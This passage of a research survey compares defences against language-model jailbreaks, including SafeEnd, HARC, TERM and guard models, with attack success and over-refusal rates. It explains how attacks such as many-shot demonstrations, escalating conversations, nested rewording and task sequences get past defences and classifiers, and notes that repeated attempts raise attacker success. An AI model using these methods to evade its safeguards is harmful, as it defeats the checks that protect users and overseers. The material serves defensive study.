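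Most of SafeEnd's average improvement on GPT-4o and Gemini came from the two conversational attacks. On AdvBench requests to GPT-4o, it reduced Crescendo's success rate from 100% to 0%. Both models already resisted planted demonstrations fairly well, with success rates of 10% to 11% for many-shot jailbreaking and PANDAS, which SafeEnd lowered to between 4% and 5%.

The measured side effects were small. On XSTest's safe prompts, Llama's refusal rate rose from 9.0% to 9.2%, whereas MUSE training raised it to 28.0%. Qwen's rose from 19.3% to 19.7%. On OKTest, another set of harmless questions, refusals rose from 8.0% to 8.4% on Llama and from 1.6% to 3.2% on Qwen. Llama's average score on seven tests of ability, two of them with long inputs, fell from 33.9 to 33.6, while MTSA lowered it to 31.3 and MUSE to 32.1.

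SafeEnd added about 0.05 seconds per answer on Llama with 64 demonstrations in the prompt. In-context refusals added 0.3 seconds and the perplexity filter added 0.9. Goal prioritisation added 7.5 seconds because it requires generating five answers.

The over-refusal tests used plain questions, so they do not show how SafeEnd affects a harmless request at the end of a long conversation about a topic like security or drugs. In that context, a refused example might make the model refuse the request.

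### The effect of position

The researchers also moved the refused example to other places in the prompt. These are the attack success rates on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Position of the example | Many-shot, HarmBench | Crescendo, HarmBench | Many-shot, AdvBench | Crescendo, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 63.5% | 77.0% | 74.8% | 86.2% |
| Start of the context | 58.0% | 71.5% | 69.0% | 80.3% |
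| Middle of the context | 42.5% | 55.8% | 51.2% | 63.0% |
| After the request | 4.2% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 0.0% |

The same words lowered attack success on HarmBench's many-shot test by 5.5 points when placed at the start of the context and by 59.3 points when placed at the end. This resembles the order effect that Dai and Patel found, in which harmful demonstrations had the most influence when they came just before the request.

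The comparison is not exact. Dai and Patel kept every demonstration before the request, while SafeEnd works best with its example after the request. Moving the example there brings it closer to the answer, but also means the request is no longer the last thing the model reads. Putting the example immediately before the request would separate these two effects, but the SafeEnd researchers did not report that test. SafeEnd also did much better with the example in the middle than at the start, whereas Dai and Patel found hardly any difference between those positions for harmful demonstrations.

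Position could also explain much of the gap between SafeEnd and the older defences. The 20 refusals that Anil and colleagues put at the start barely helped, while their warnings, one of which came at the end, worked very well. The SafeEnd trial included neither a reminder after the request nor a version with the older method's ten refused examples moved there, so it is hard to know whether a refused example works better there than any other safety text.

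The advantage of the last position may not carry over to diffusion language models. These models start with blanks and fill them in over several rounds, using the text on both sides, so there is no single point just before the answer begins. In *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates*, Gan, Cheng and colleagues (October 2026) tested Self-Reminder on three diffusion models against an attack designed for them. Attack success on HarmBench fell slightly but remained between 69.5% and 72.0%. It rose on all three models on JailbreakBench and did not fall on StrongREJECT. Nobody has tested whether the reminder's position is the reason.

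### Demonstrations as temporary fine-tuning

The SafeEnd researchers argue that planted demonstrations act like temporary fine-tuning. In ordinary fine-tuning, a developer shows the model an example, calculates how far its output is from the desired answer (the loss), and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The researchers propose that reading a demonstration shifts the model's activations much as a small weight adjustment of this kind would, but only until the conversation ends.

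They start with an imaginary training step on the N demonstrations in the prompt. Let θ be the model's weights and L_i the loss on demonstration i. The gradient ∇L_i is the direction in which changing the weights would raise that loss fastest, so training moves the other way:

change in θ = −(η/N) Σ ∇L_i

Here η sets the size of the step. Now let Z(x) be the model's activations for the harmful request x. If the change in the weights is small, the change in the activations is roughly proportional to it:

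ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N) Σ ∇Z(x) ∇L_i

This is a first-order approximation, so it keeps the proportional part of the change and drops the smaller corrections. In the theory, harmful demonstrations push the activations towards compliance, and an example of a refusal pushes them back.

The main evidence is a plot of the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, in two dimensions chosen to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Every prompt ended with the same harmful request. As the number of demonstrations rose from 1 to 16, the points moved steadily from the harmful region to the harmless one, on both Llama and Qwen. This shows that demonstrations change how the model represents the prompt, but many other theories would also predict that. A more specific test, which the paper does not report, would be to fine-tune a copy of the model on the same demonstrations and check whether its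 activations move in the same direction.

The formula is also hard to reconcile with the fact it is meant to explain, that the attack grows stronger with more demonstrations. Dividing by N turns the sum into an average. If each demonstration pushes the activations by 2 units, the average push is 2 units whether there is one demonstration or 100. Real demonstrations vary, so adding more would make the average steadier, but it would not make the expected push larger.

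A plain sum would give 2 units and 200 units, and the paper's formula for actual malicious fine-tuning uses one. The formula for activations would give the same growth if η increased in proportion to N, but the paper gives no such rule. Steady growth without limit would also break the assumption that the change is small.

An average can produce growth if something else competes with the demonstrations for the model's attention. Anil and colleagues worked this out for a simplified model in which one attention head collects information from all n demonstrations. The head also gives some attention to a token at the very start of the text. If it attends equally to each demonstration, their combined share of its attention is n/(n + c), where c measures the pull of the opening token. With c set to 8 for illustration:

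| Demonstrations | Share of attention |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 8 | 50% |
| 32 | 80% |
| 256 | 97% |

The influence of the demonstrations rises quickly and then levels off. When they vary in content, the remaining gap follows a power law, shrinking roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of their number. This is closer to measured results, including the power law that Ackerman and Panickssery found on Llama-3.1-8B. The simplified model is only a possible explanation, because Anil and colleagues left testing it to later work.

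The position results are a bigger problem for the formula, since an average is the same in any order. The researchers propose that their single example is strong because a refusal produces a much larger gradient than a harmful demonstration. But a larger gradient should help wherever the example appears, and the example hardly helped at the start. The paper contains another formula, in which each token updates the model's effective weights in turn, so order could matter, but the researchers did not use it to predict the effect of position.

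The theory also applies the correction at the wrong point in the text. It adds the refused example's effect to the activations at the user's request, but an example that comes after the request can only change activations at later tokens, such as those at the start of the answer, where Chowdhury and colleagues made their edits. The same is true of a roleplay template's closing instructions.

Kim and colleagues made some attacks succeed by filling a long context with meaningless text. Such text contains no harmful answers to learn from, so temporary fine-tuning cannot be the whole explanation for failures in long contexts. It may still accurately describe what harmful demonstrations do in shorter contexts. SafeEnd's results do not depend on this theory. A simpler explanation, that the model gives extra weight to the last text in its input, fits them at least as well.

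### Doubts about the SafeEnd figures

The paper is inconsistent about how many demonstrations it used. The main results, labelled as using 32 demonstrations, give attack success rates on HarmBench without a defence of 63.5% for Llama and 39.5% for Qwen. But in a later test that varied the number from 32 to 256, Llama reached 63.5% at 64 demonstrations, and Qwen rose from 22.0% at 32 to 39.5% at 256. The main table may therefore show each model's highest success rate instead of its rate at 32. If so, SafeEnd's benefit for Qwen at 32 demonstrations is smaller than it appears in the table, though still large, because the success rate with SafeEnd stayed at or below about 3.5% throughout.

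The undefended rates are also hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' earlier tests, in which harmful exchanges after an ordinary instruction never worked on Llama-3.1-8B. Kim and colleagues used a different judge and different requests, which may explain some of the gap.

The older defences gave surprisingly uniform results. On Llama, in-context refusals removed 12% to 15% of the undefended success rate in all eight combinations, and the perplexity filter removed 10% to 12%. A perplexity filter either blocks a prompt or lets it through, so one would expect its effect to differ between a long list of planted examples and a slowly escalating conversation. Nothing in the paper explains the pattern, and replication by another team would be valuable.

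The model might also respond to the refused example instead of the user's request, because it reads the example's complete question and refusal just before it writes. LlamaGuard-3 would label such an answer safe, and the trial would count as a success for the defence. This possibility is worth checking because SafeEnd scored exactly zero in all 16 tests with conversational attacks, better than on the planted demonstrations it was designed for.

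In the ability tests, Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell only from 78.1 to 77.8, so the model was not regularly losing track of the question. But no harmful demonstrations preceded those problems. The researchers could settle the matter by reporting how many answers clearly refused the user's actual request, and by placing harmless requests after harmful demonstrations.

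The prompts were also fairly short. Those sent to GPT-4o averaged about 2,650 tokens with SafeEnd added, compared with the nearly 70,000 that Anil and colleagues reached. SafeEnd remained effective as the number of demonstrations rose to 256, including on Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, but this does not show that it would work in a context of 100,000 tokens.

### Attackers who try again

No attack in the SafeEnd trial was designed to overcome the defence's final example, although X-teaming does adjust to the model's replies. An attacker could prepare for the example because it never changes and the paper prints it in full. The researchers call for tests with more adaptive adversaries.

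Bayoumi and colleagues show how much an attacker's persistence can affect other text defences. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the same two open models as the SafeEnd trial. They first sent each of the 300 HarmBench requests once. Then they let another model, Mistral-7B, try each request up to ten times, reading the replies and revising its prompt.

| Model and defence | One fixed prompt | Up to ten attempts | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
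|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 21.7% | 47.7% | 8.0% |
| Llama, reminder | 8.0% | 16.3% | 22.8% |
| Llama, spotlighting | 7.0% | 31.3% | 13.6% |
| Qwen, none | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% |
| Qwen, reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen, spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 12.4% |

On Llama, the reminder and spotlighting looked equally good against one fixed prompt, but spotlighting failed almost twice as often as the reminder when the attacker had ten attempts. Bayoumi and colleagues suggest that an attacker can argue a model out of treating a message as data more easily than out of a plainly stated safety duty. On Qwen, the two defences remained about equal, and neither was strong.

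The reminder had a better result on Llama, but it also made the model refuse almost three times as many safe prompts as before. For each extra point of refusals on safe prompts, the reminder lowered the ten-attempt success rate by about 2 points on Llama, compared with nearly 12 on Qwen. In *SoK*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran nine jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-4B and similarly found that the value of a defence varied greatly with the model and the attack.

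On Qwen, adding a reminder to spotlighting lowered the success rate of the fixed prompts by only 2 percentage points, to 18.3%. Both defences rely on the model to obey an added instruction, and on Qwen they mostly failed on the same requests.

Most of the attacker's gain came from the extra attempts rather than from reading the replies. In a sample of 100 requests to undefended Qwen, the attacker succeeded on 72 when it could read the replies and on 70 when it could not. The attacker did not know which defence it faced, and one that did might succeed more often. The ten-attempt test took about four minutes per request on one consumer graphics card, so it would be practical to run it next on SafeEnd with the same two models.

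## Defences that change the model

A defence in the input text works only if the model follows it. A developer who controls the weights has other options, such as training the model on attacks or adjusting its activations while it generates text. Two studies reached opposite conclusions about how well training can defend against many-shot jailbreaking.

### The dispute over the slope

Anil and colleagues fine-tuned a model on many-shot prompts that had up to ten demonstrations and ended in a harmless answer, then tested it with up to 30 demonstrations. Training raised the power law's intercept but barely changed its slope. The model became less likely to answer a plain harmful request, but each extra demonstration still helped the attacker about as much as before. Reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude 2.0 model gave the same result.

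They also tested prompts with harmless demonstrated answers. After enough fine-tuning, adding more of these answers made no difference, because the model already answered that way. This may help explain why putting 20 refusals before an attack did so little to protect Claude 2.0.

Ackerman and Panickssery found that training could flatten the slope. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples. The attack examples contained 8 to 65 demonstrations of an assistant answering harmful questions or insulting the user, and each example ended with a refusal or a reply without insults. Only this final reply counted towards the training loss, so the model did not learn to imitate the demonstrations. The rest of the data was ordinary conversations and some number-sequence puzzles, which the researchers added to preserve in-context learning.

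They combined this training with role-tag removal, in which the company hosting the model deletes the reserved role markers from anything a user types. An attacker then has to use imitation markers to separate the planted turns. Half of the attack examples in training used these.

The slope is the change in the logarithm of a harmful answer's average negative log-likelihood per token with each doubling of the number of demonstrations. A negative slope means the attack gets stronger as it gets longer, while a slope of zero means extra demonstrations have no effect.

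| Defence | Harmful questions, set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Insults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-tag removal | −0.022 | −0.003 | −0.007 | −0.013 |
| Fine-tuning | −0.011 | +0.010 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| Both | −0.013 | +0.003 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

Set 1 and the insults were new examples from the same sources as the training data. Sets 2 and 3 came from other sources, so the flattening carried over to unfamiliar questions. Role-tag removal alone made the slope significantly flatter on all three sets of harmful questions, but the slope for insults was −0.013, the same as with no defence.

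Claude 3.5 Sonnet also judged whether the model's answers were appropriate after the longest attacks, which had 28 demonstrations for set 3 and 48 for the others:

| Defence | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Insults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 71% | 79% | 4% |
| Role-tag removal | 99% | 100% | 100% | 27% |
| Fine-tuning | 98% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| Both | 98% | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Role-tag removal stopped almost all harmful answers on set 1, even though it left a steeper slope there than anywhere else in the table. The attack was still getting stronger at 48 demonstrations but was not yet strong enough to succeed often. From the slope that remained after fine-tuning, Ackerman and Panickssery projected that harmful answers on set 1 would begin at around 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. They did not test this because they took the model's context window to be 8,192 tokens. Kim and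 colleagues ran the same model on much longer inputs, so someone could test the projection.

Most of the measured side effects were small. On OR-Bench, a set of harmful requests and harmless ones that look harmful, the fine-tuned model refused fewer of the harmless requests and no fewer of the harmful ones. It also did as well as before on a task it could learn only from examples, which involved relabelling strings of ones and zeros. The training data included similar puzzles, so this is limited evidence that in-context learning survived. The average score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 7.85 to 7.73, which could be chance. But when judges compared answers in long harmless conversations side by side, they preferred the original model by more than two to one, apparently because the fine-tuned one explained less and used fewer lists.

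Differences in design could explain why the two studies disagree. Ackerman and Panickssery credit the imitation markers in their training data, and write that without these markers the fine-tuned model does not generalise beyond its training set. The length of the training attacks could matter just as much. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten demonstrations and tested on up to 30, so much of their test lay beyond the training range. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 demonstrations of harmful answers and tested on up to 48. Their model may have learned to resist attacks of the lengths it saw in training but remain vulnerable to longer ones.

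The studies also used different models. Larger Claude models had steeper slopes, and Llama-3.1-8B is small. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that Llama resisted imitation markers partly because it could not parse them. If so, removing role tags would protect a more capable model less. Neither study varied these factors one at a time. A simple test would be to train one copy of Llama on short attacks and another on long ones, then give both 256 demonstrations.

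### Training on whole conversations

Planted demonstrations are a fake conversation history, but in a real conversation a harmless-looking reply from the model may lead to a harmful one two turns later. *MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) targets this problem by training an attacking model and a target model against each other so that both improve.

The attacking model, based on Zephyr-7B, first learned from examples to assess the conversation before each message and choose a technique, such as roleplay or splitting a request into innocent-looking parts. It then attacked the target in conversations of up to five rounds. The researchers updated both models and repeated the process three times, so the target faced attacks on its current weaknesses. Each iteration used 600 harmful goals and 1,000 harmless prompts.

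MTSA scores a reply by how the conversation ends. At a given point, the system takes two possible replies, r and r′, and plays out the conversation from each. A reward model rates the two endings for safety and helpfulness, giving R and R′. Training then minimises:

[(1/η)(log(π_new(r)/π_old(r)) − log(π_new(r′)/π_old(r′))) − (R − R′)]²

Here π_old and π_new are the probabilities of a reply before and after the update, and η sets how far the model may move. Suppose η is 1, both replies start equally likely, and the endings score 0.9 and 0.2. The loss reaches zero when the difference in log-probability is 0.7, which makes r about twice as likely as r′ because e^0.7 is about 2.

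*MUSE* (2025) also uses conversational attacks to train safer models. It finds the attacks with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations and spends more effort on the promising ones. MUSE's own attack succeeded 1.5% and 5.5% of the time on two of the trained models, but 47.5% of the time on a third. Two conversational attacks from other teams succeeded at most 16.5% of the time on any of the three, so the training transferred to other attacks of the same general kind.

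In the SafeEnd trial, MTSA and MUSE each cut the average attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B by more than half. Two of the four attacks were conversations, like those in training, and the other two used planted demonstrations, so the average does not show how well protection learned from conversations carries over to planted demonstrations. Training also takes more computing power than adding a sentence to the prompt. Guo and colleagues used eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. It can also make a model refuse more safe prompts, and in the SafeEnd trial MUSE roughly tripled these refusals.

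### Stating the intent first

Many templates hide a harmful request behind a cover story. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) trained models to write down the real request in a prompt before answering it.

The researchers took 100 jailbreak prompts from an existing dataset that also gave each request in plain form. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, used both versions to write a short explanation of the hidden intent, followed by a safe answer. The researchers added five harmless prompts for every jailbreak, also with statements of intent. These statements did not label the prompt safe or harmful, because a wrong label could cause a needless refusal. After training, software adds a marker after each user prompt that makes the model begin by stating the intent.

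These are the attack success rates before and after training:

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model revises the prompt | 88% → 19% | 99% → 22% | 98% → 40% |
| Nested fiction | 49% → 0% | 63% → 6% | 86% → 0% |
| Automated search | 90% → 7% | 99% → 49% | 63% → 0% |
| Forced compliant opening | 41% → 3% | 56% → 3% | Not tested |

An attack counted as a success only if the judge gave the answer the maximum harmfulness score of 10, so the success rate leaves out some partly harmful answers. After training, GPT-4.1-mini's answers to the revised prompts still had an average score of 6.5, although only 40% of them counted as successes.

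Asking an untrained model to analyse the intent worked much less reliably. On Qwen, the revised prompts still succeeded 89% of the time with this instruction. They succeeded 100% of the time after ordinary safety fine-tuning, but that training data contained no jailbreak prompts. The comparison therefore does not separate the benefit of stating the intent from the benefit of seeing jailbreaks in training. Training a model on the same 100 jailbreaks and safe answers, without the statements of intent, would have settled this.

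The training jailbreaks came from a different collection than the test attacks, but both relied heavily on cover stories and rewording. Yeo and colleagues left out attacks with planted demonstrations because these succeeded less than half the time on undefended models. That is a weak reason, since two of the attacks they kept also succeeded less than half the time on Llama. They report that the method preserves general ability and reduces over-refusal. However, it adds text to the start of every answer, including answers to harmless questions.

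### Raising the harmfulness and refusal signals together

Chua and colleagues found that attacks that reword or disguise a harmful request can suppress the model's harmfulness signal before the model begins to answer. The signal often returns while the model is writing the harmful answer, but too late to trigger a refusal. Their training method, HARC, is designed to make harmful requests activate both the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction, at the end of the prompt and over the first 32 tokens of the answer.

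Let h be the cosine similarity between the model's activations and the harmfulness direction, and f the same for the refusal direction. For a harmful prompt, the loss is:

max(0, m − h) + max(0, m − f)

Here m is a target value. If m is 0.5, h is 0.6 and f is 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.4, and training raises the refusal signal, f. For a harmless prompt, the loss is max(0, h) + max(0, f), which pushes both signals down to zero or below. The formulas don't directly tie h to f, so the connection has to come from training raising both on the same prompts. The two directions did become more similar in the layers that Chua and colleagues trained.

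Further terms in the loss teach the model to write refusals and keep its answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's. These are the results on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | Attack success, mean of four attacks | Success when disguised as code | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Mean ability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 43.0% | 35.0% | 10.9% | 66.8 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 15.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% | 64.7 |
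| Preference optimisation | 6.7% | 15.7% | 48.8% | 64.5 |
| Circuit Breakers | 12.0% | 27.7% | 11.3% | 66.6 |
| HARC | 9.2% | 29.0% | 3.5% | 67.0 |
| HARC and preference optimisation | 1.5% | 6.0% | 10.0% | 66.0 |

Circuit Breakers is an older method that trains a model to divert its activations when it handles harmful content. Refusal fine-tuning is the most informative comparison because it used the same data as HARC. HARC had a lower attack success rate and refused far fewer safe prompts, so its advantage comes from the training objective rather than the examples. On Qwen2.5-7B, HARC lowered average attack success from 63.2% to 13.3%. Adding preference optimisation raised this to 26.0%, so the combination that did best on Llama does not do best on every model.

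HARC had the least effect on requests disguised as code. It can only strengthen a model's response to these requests if the model already shows some sign of recognising the harm. On the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, these attacks still succeeded 24.2% of the time after training, compared with less than 1% for each of the other three types of attack.

Chua and colleagues took their training prompts from the Circuit Breakers project and checked that none appeared in the tests. This makes HARC's trial a stricter test of transfer than training and testing on the same kinds of attack, although two of the four attacks also appeared in the analysis that inspired the method. They did not test attacks designed to defeat HARC, and the main trial contained no planted demonstrations. Anyone with access to the weights could undo the training with about 160 harmful examples. This is a serious weakness for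 open models, but not for models that users can reach only through a company's service.

### Recovering after a bad start

Refusal training usually teaches a model how to begin its answer, but it may teach the model little about how to stop once an attack has got it past the opening words. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) address this in *Adversarial Self-Distillation* by training the model on answers it produces under attack.

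The method uses two copies of the model. One, the student, receives the jailbreak and starts to answer. The other, the teacher, receives the plain request and the words the student has written so far. At each position, the teacher provides probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student towards them. The loss is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v))

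The sum runs over possible next tokens v, where p is the student's probability for each token and q is the teacher's. If the student gives 90% to a word that continues the harmful answer and 10% to one that begins a refusal, while the teacher gives the reverse, D is about 1.76. D is zero when the student and teacher give the same probabilities. Matching the teacher helps only if the teacher would stop giving the harmful answer, so for Llama the researchers also told the teacher that the request was harmful and that it had to refuse.

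They compared the result with DAT, an earlier method that trains on a wide range of attacks and fixed refusals. The first column of figures is the share of 100 requests on which at least one of several attacks succeeded:

| Model | Training | Any attack succeeded | Safe XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | None added | 100% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DAT | 44% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Self-distillation | 14% | 31.2% |
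| Llama-3-8B | None added | 100% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | DAT | 47% | 42.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Self-distillation | 8% | 44.0% |

Self-distillation caused severe over-refusal in Qwen, which then answered fewer than a third of the safe prompts. It refused 68% of those that used a word with a second, violent meaning, up from 8%. It also called a request to end a Python process inappropriate before explaining how to do it. Multiple-choice scores hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem. The training already included harmless prompts to limit over-refusal. In a test on Llama with one round of training, leaving them out made the model refuse every safe prompt.

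The training and test attacks were largely the same types applied to different requests. The results therefore show that the training generalises to new requests, but provide little evidence that it generalises to new kinds of attack. Each round generated about 228,000 attack attempts, far more than the other training methods described here needed.

The trial also casts doubt on averages from easier tests. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that at least one attack succeeded on 98% of requests to a Llama-3-8B model trained with Circuit Breakers, whereas the method's average attack success rate in the HARC trial was 12.0%. The models and attacks differed, but much of the gap comes from counting a request as broken if any attack works. HARC has not yet been tested this way.

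### Adjusting activations while the model runs

Ackerman and Panickssery also tried adding vectors to Llama's activations to help it distinguish its own words from the user's. The vectors were either too weak to stop many-shot attacks or strong enough to disrupt ordinary in-context learning. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scales the changes that one layer of the model makes to its activations, rather than adding a fixed vector.

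TERM decides how much to intervene by measuring how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens. If a head gives the i-th of n tokens a share p_i of its attention, the normalised entropy is:

H = −(1/log n) Σ p_i log p_i

With four tokens, the entropy H is 1 when attention is spread equally and 0 when it all falls on one token. Shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give about 0.68. TERM records the average entropy near the end of the prompt and compares it with the entropy while the model writes. A sustained rise increases a control value, C, between 0 and 1. The system then multiplies the layer's update by 1 − βC, where β sets the sensitivity. This multiplier can shrink the update or, if negative, reverse it, but it cannot go below −1.

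These are the shares of attacks that failed without TERM and with it:

| Attack family | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona template | 57% → 89% | 92% → 100% | 6% → 83% |
| Automatically evolved prompts | 30% → 99% | 47% → 99% | 31% → 84% |
| Cipher | 0% → 99% | 0% → 97% | 0% → 100% |
| Searched strings of characters | 60% → 100% | 88% → 100% | 90% → 92% |
| Mixed techniques | 61% → 98% | 46% → 96% | 57% → 87% |
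| Translation | 22% → 97% | 14% → 99% | 1% → 90% |
| Rewriting and nesting | 37% → 97% | 3% → 98% | 27% → 89% |
| Average | 38.1% → 97.0% | 41.4% → 98.4% | 30.3% → 89.3% |

TERM averaged 3 to 7 points higher than AdaSteer, the best of seven rival methods, though AdaSteer did better against the persona template on Llama and Gemma. The average refusal rate for harmless prompts fell on all three models, from 5.6% to 1.4% on Llama. The model ran at 94.3% of its normal speed.

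The gains were much smaller on some other models. On Qwen3-8B, the average rose only from 66.7% to 68.4%, and 86% of the rewriting and nesting attacks still worked. On Qwen3-14B, refusal of harmless prompts rose from 2.9% to 7.4%. Developers could not assume that the results on the three main models would carry over to another model, even one in the same family.

When Dang and colleagues prevented the multiplier from going below zero, only 41.7% of attacks on Llama failed, barely more than with no defence. TERM therefore works by reversing the layer's update, since weakening it does little. Reversing the update could also make an answer incoherent, and an incoherent answer would count as a successful defence. The model answered ordinary instructions about as well as before, but that does not show what happens when TERM intervenes strongly. Counting how many blocked attacks ended in a clear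 refusal would help show how many ended in incoherent answers instead.

TERM does not train on attacks, so its results cannot come from memorising them. The researchers chose which layer to monitor by comparing plain harmful requests with school mathematics problems, but the two sets differ in much more than harmfulness. They left multi-turn and adaptive attacks to later work, and none of the seven attack families used a long run of planted demonstrations.

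### New attacks and mixed contexts

Jailbreak prompts with different wording may produce similar activations in a model. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, collected 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers and compared the activations they produced in Mistral-7B. On a two-dimensional plot, prompts from different papers overlapped heavily. If they also overlap in the full activation space, a defence could pass a test on a new attack because the model had been trained on attacks that produce similar activations.

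The team then fine-tuned the model on small sets of jailbreaks, choosing them either at random or to cover as wide a range of activations as possible. With 100 training jailbreaks, the model refused 498 of 2,000 test prompts after the wide selection and 461 after the random one. Doubling the number of jailbreaks had a much larger effect than changing how they were chosen, as the model refused only 141 prompts after training on a wide selection of 50.

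None of the main trials of these defences put harmful and harmless demonstrations in the same context. Training can change how a model responds to such mixtures, as the shift in OLMo around preference optimisation suggests. Ackerman and Panickssery's model was trained on long, uniform runs of bad answers and may have learned to recognise the run itself. It could then fail when harmless exchanges break up the pattern, or refuse an innocent question that follows a series of harmful ones. The second failure seems somewhat less likely because, in their insult examples, the model learned to answer innocent questions politely instead of refusing. They fine-tuned the model on a single GPU, so repeating the work with the mixtures and orders that Dai and Patel used would take fairly little compute.

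## Trials of guard models and layered defences

A guard model runs separately from the main model, scores text for harmfulness, and blocks text that scores above a threshold. A persona prompt that gets the main model to answer may not affect the guard, because the guard does not write the answer. In that case, an attack has to get both a harmful answer from the main model and a low score from the guard.

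### What a guard model can see

An input guard must judge a request by the attacker's wording. An output guard reads the answer, either alone or with the prompt. If it reads only the answer, a cover story in the prompt cannot mislead it, but it may miss a code word that only the prompt explains.

The threshold at which a guard model blocks text matters as much as the model itself, because lowering it catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text. Anthropic calls the extra room left by a lower threshold a "safety margin" and made it wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models.

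Harmless tasks around a harmful request make it harder to detect. A guard usually classifies the whole text at once, so it has to detect one harmful task among many harmless ones and flag the whole text because of it. If the attacker also splits the request into pieces, no single passage looks like a harmful request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who got past an input classifier at Anthropic this way. An output guard has a similar problem when only a small part of a long reply is harmful.

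### The design of CASCADE

In the broadest trial of combined defences, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (September 2026) compared 19 attacks and 15 defences. They list six stages at which a defence can act: training, input guard, input modification, intervention while the model runs, revision of the output, and output guard. They tested input guards, input modification and output guards, all of which work without access to the model's weights. Each attack had to succeed in a single message from a user who could see only the model's replies.

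Luo and Han first chose the most effective attacks and dropped the defences that did most damage to ordinary answers. They then tested the remaining defences one stage at a time and combined the best across stages. They measured ordinary answers with AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. They tested the attacks on 100 requests from JailbreakBench and used the HarmBench classifier to judge the answers. In their own check, the classifier agreed with human labels on 82% of answers from undefended models and 90% from defended ones.

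Well-known persona templates did not make the final list. On GPT-4o, the three they tried never succeeded, while plain requests did 7% of the time. On Claude Sonnet 4, none exceeded 1%, against 5% for plain requests. Luo and Han think that newer models have had training against fixed personas. These five attacks remained:

| Name in the study | What the attack does | Queries in one run | Query limit |
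|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Combines a template with a string found by automated search | 1 | 15 |
| DSN | Adds strings found by automated search | 5 | 15 |
| Refusal | Forbids the usual refusal phrases | 1 | 5 |
| SeqBreak | Places the request in a sequence of tasks | 3 | 36 |
| ReNeLLM | Has a second model reword and nest the request | 20 | 80 |

### One run and a query limit

Luo and Han report two success rates. Let I(d, n, v) be 1 if variant v of an attack succeeds on request d in run n, and 0 otherwise, with D requests and N runs:

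success in one run = (1/(N·D)) Σ_n Σ_d max_v I(d, n, v)

success within the limit = (1/D) Σ_d max_(n,v) I(d, n, v)

One run tries each variant once. SeqBreak has three variants, so its limit of 36 queries allows 12 runs. The second measure counts a request as broken if any of the 36 queries works.

The query limits make attacks comparable within a group but not across groups. On Vicuna, requests with no jailbreak succeeded 58% of the time within 5 queries, 83% within 15, 94% within 36 and 98% within 80. On GPT-4o, the rate rose only from 7% to 11% between 5 and 80 queries. The choice of limit therefore affects the measured success rate much more for a model that sometimes complies than for one that refuses consistently.

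### One guard against two attacks

Meta's Llama Guard 3, used as an output guard, shows how much a result can depend on the attack:

| Attack and model | One run, no guard | One run, guard | Within limit, no guard | Within limit, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, Vicuna | 83.3% | 1.5% | 100% | 6% |
| Adaptive, GPT-3.5 | 92.7% | 1.4% | 100% | 4% |
| SeqBreak, Vicuna | 51.7% | 35.3% | 100% | 97% |
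| SeqBreak, GPT-3.5 | 86.3% | 74.3% | 100% | 97% |

The guard almost eliminated the Adaptive attack on both models. On GPT-3.5, it lowered SeqBreak's single-run success rate only from 86% to 74%, and an attacker who used all 36 queries still succeeded on 97 of the 100 requests. Across all five attacks and both models, the guard cut success within the query limit by an average of 67%, with individual reductions ranging from 3% to 97%.

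Some guards stop a sequence of tasks better than others. As an output guard, WildGuard lowered SeqBreak's success in one run to 15.5% on Vicuna and 30.3% on GPT-3.5. As an input guard, it lowered success further, to 6.8% and 15.1%. But ReNeLLM still succeeded against the input guard on 60% and 72% of requests within the limit, so WildGuard found rewording harder to catch there than a sequence of tasks. Luo and Han do not explain why the output guards struggled with SeqBreak, but one possible reason is that a long reply mixes harmless and harmful tasks.

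Repeated attempts help an attacker less than the success rate per run suggests. With WildGuard protecting Vicuna, 15.5% of requests got through per run. If the runs were independent, 87% would have got through at least once in 12 runs. The measured figure was 65%, because some requests got through repeatedly and others never did.

### The best combinations

Luo and Han recommend three combinations for different needs. The reductions below are averages over the five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, within the query limits. The figures for answer quality are average changes in AlpacaEval scores on three other models.

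| Defence | Reduction in attack success | Change in answer quality | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two input guards, a reminder and three output guards | 97.4% | −9.2% | +2.16 s |
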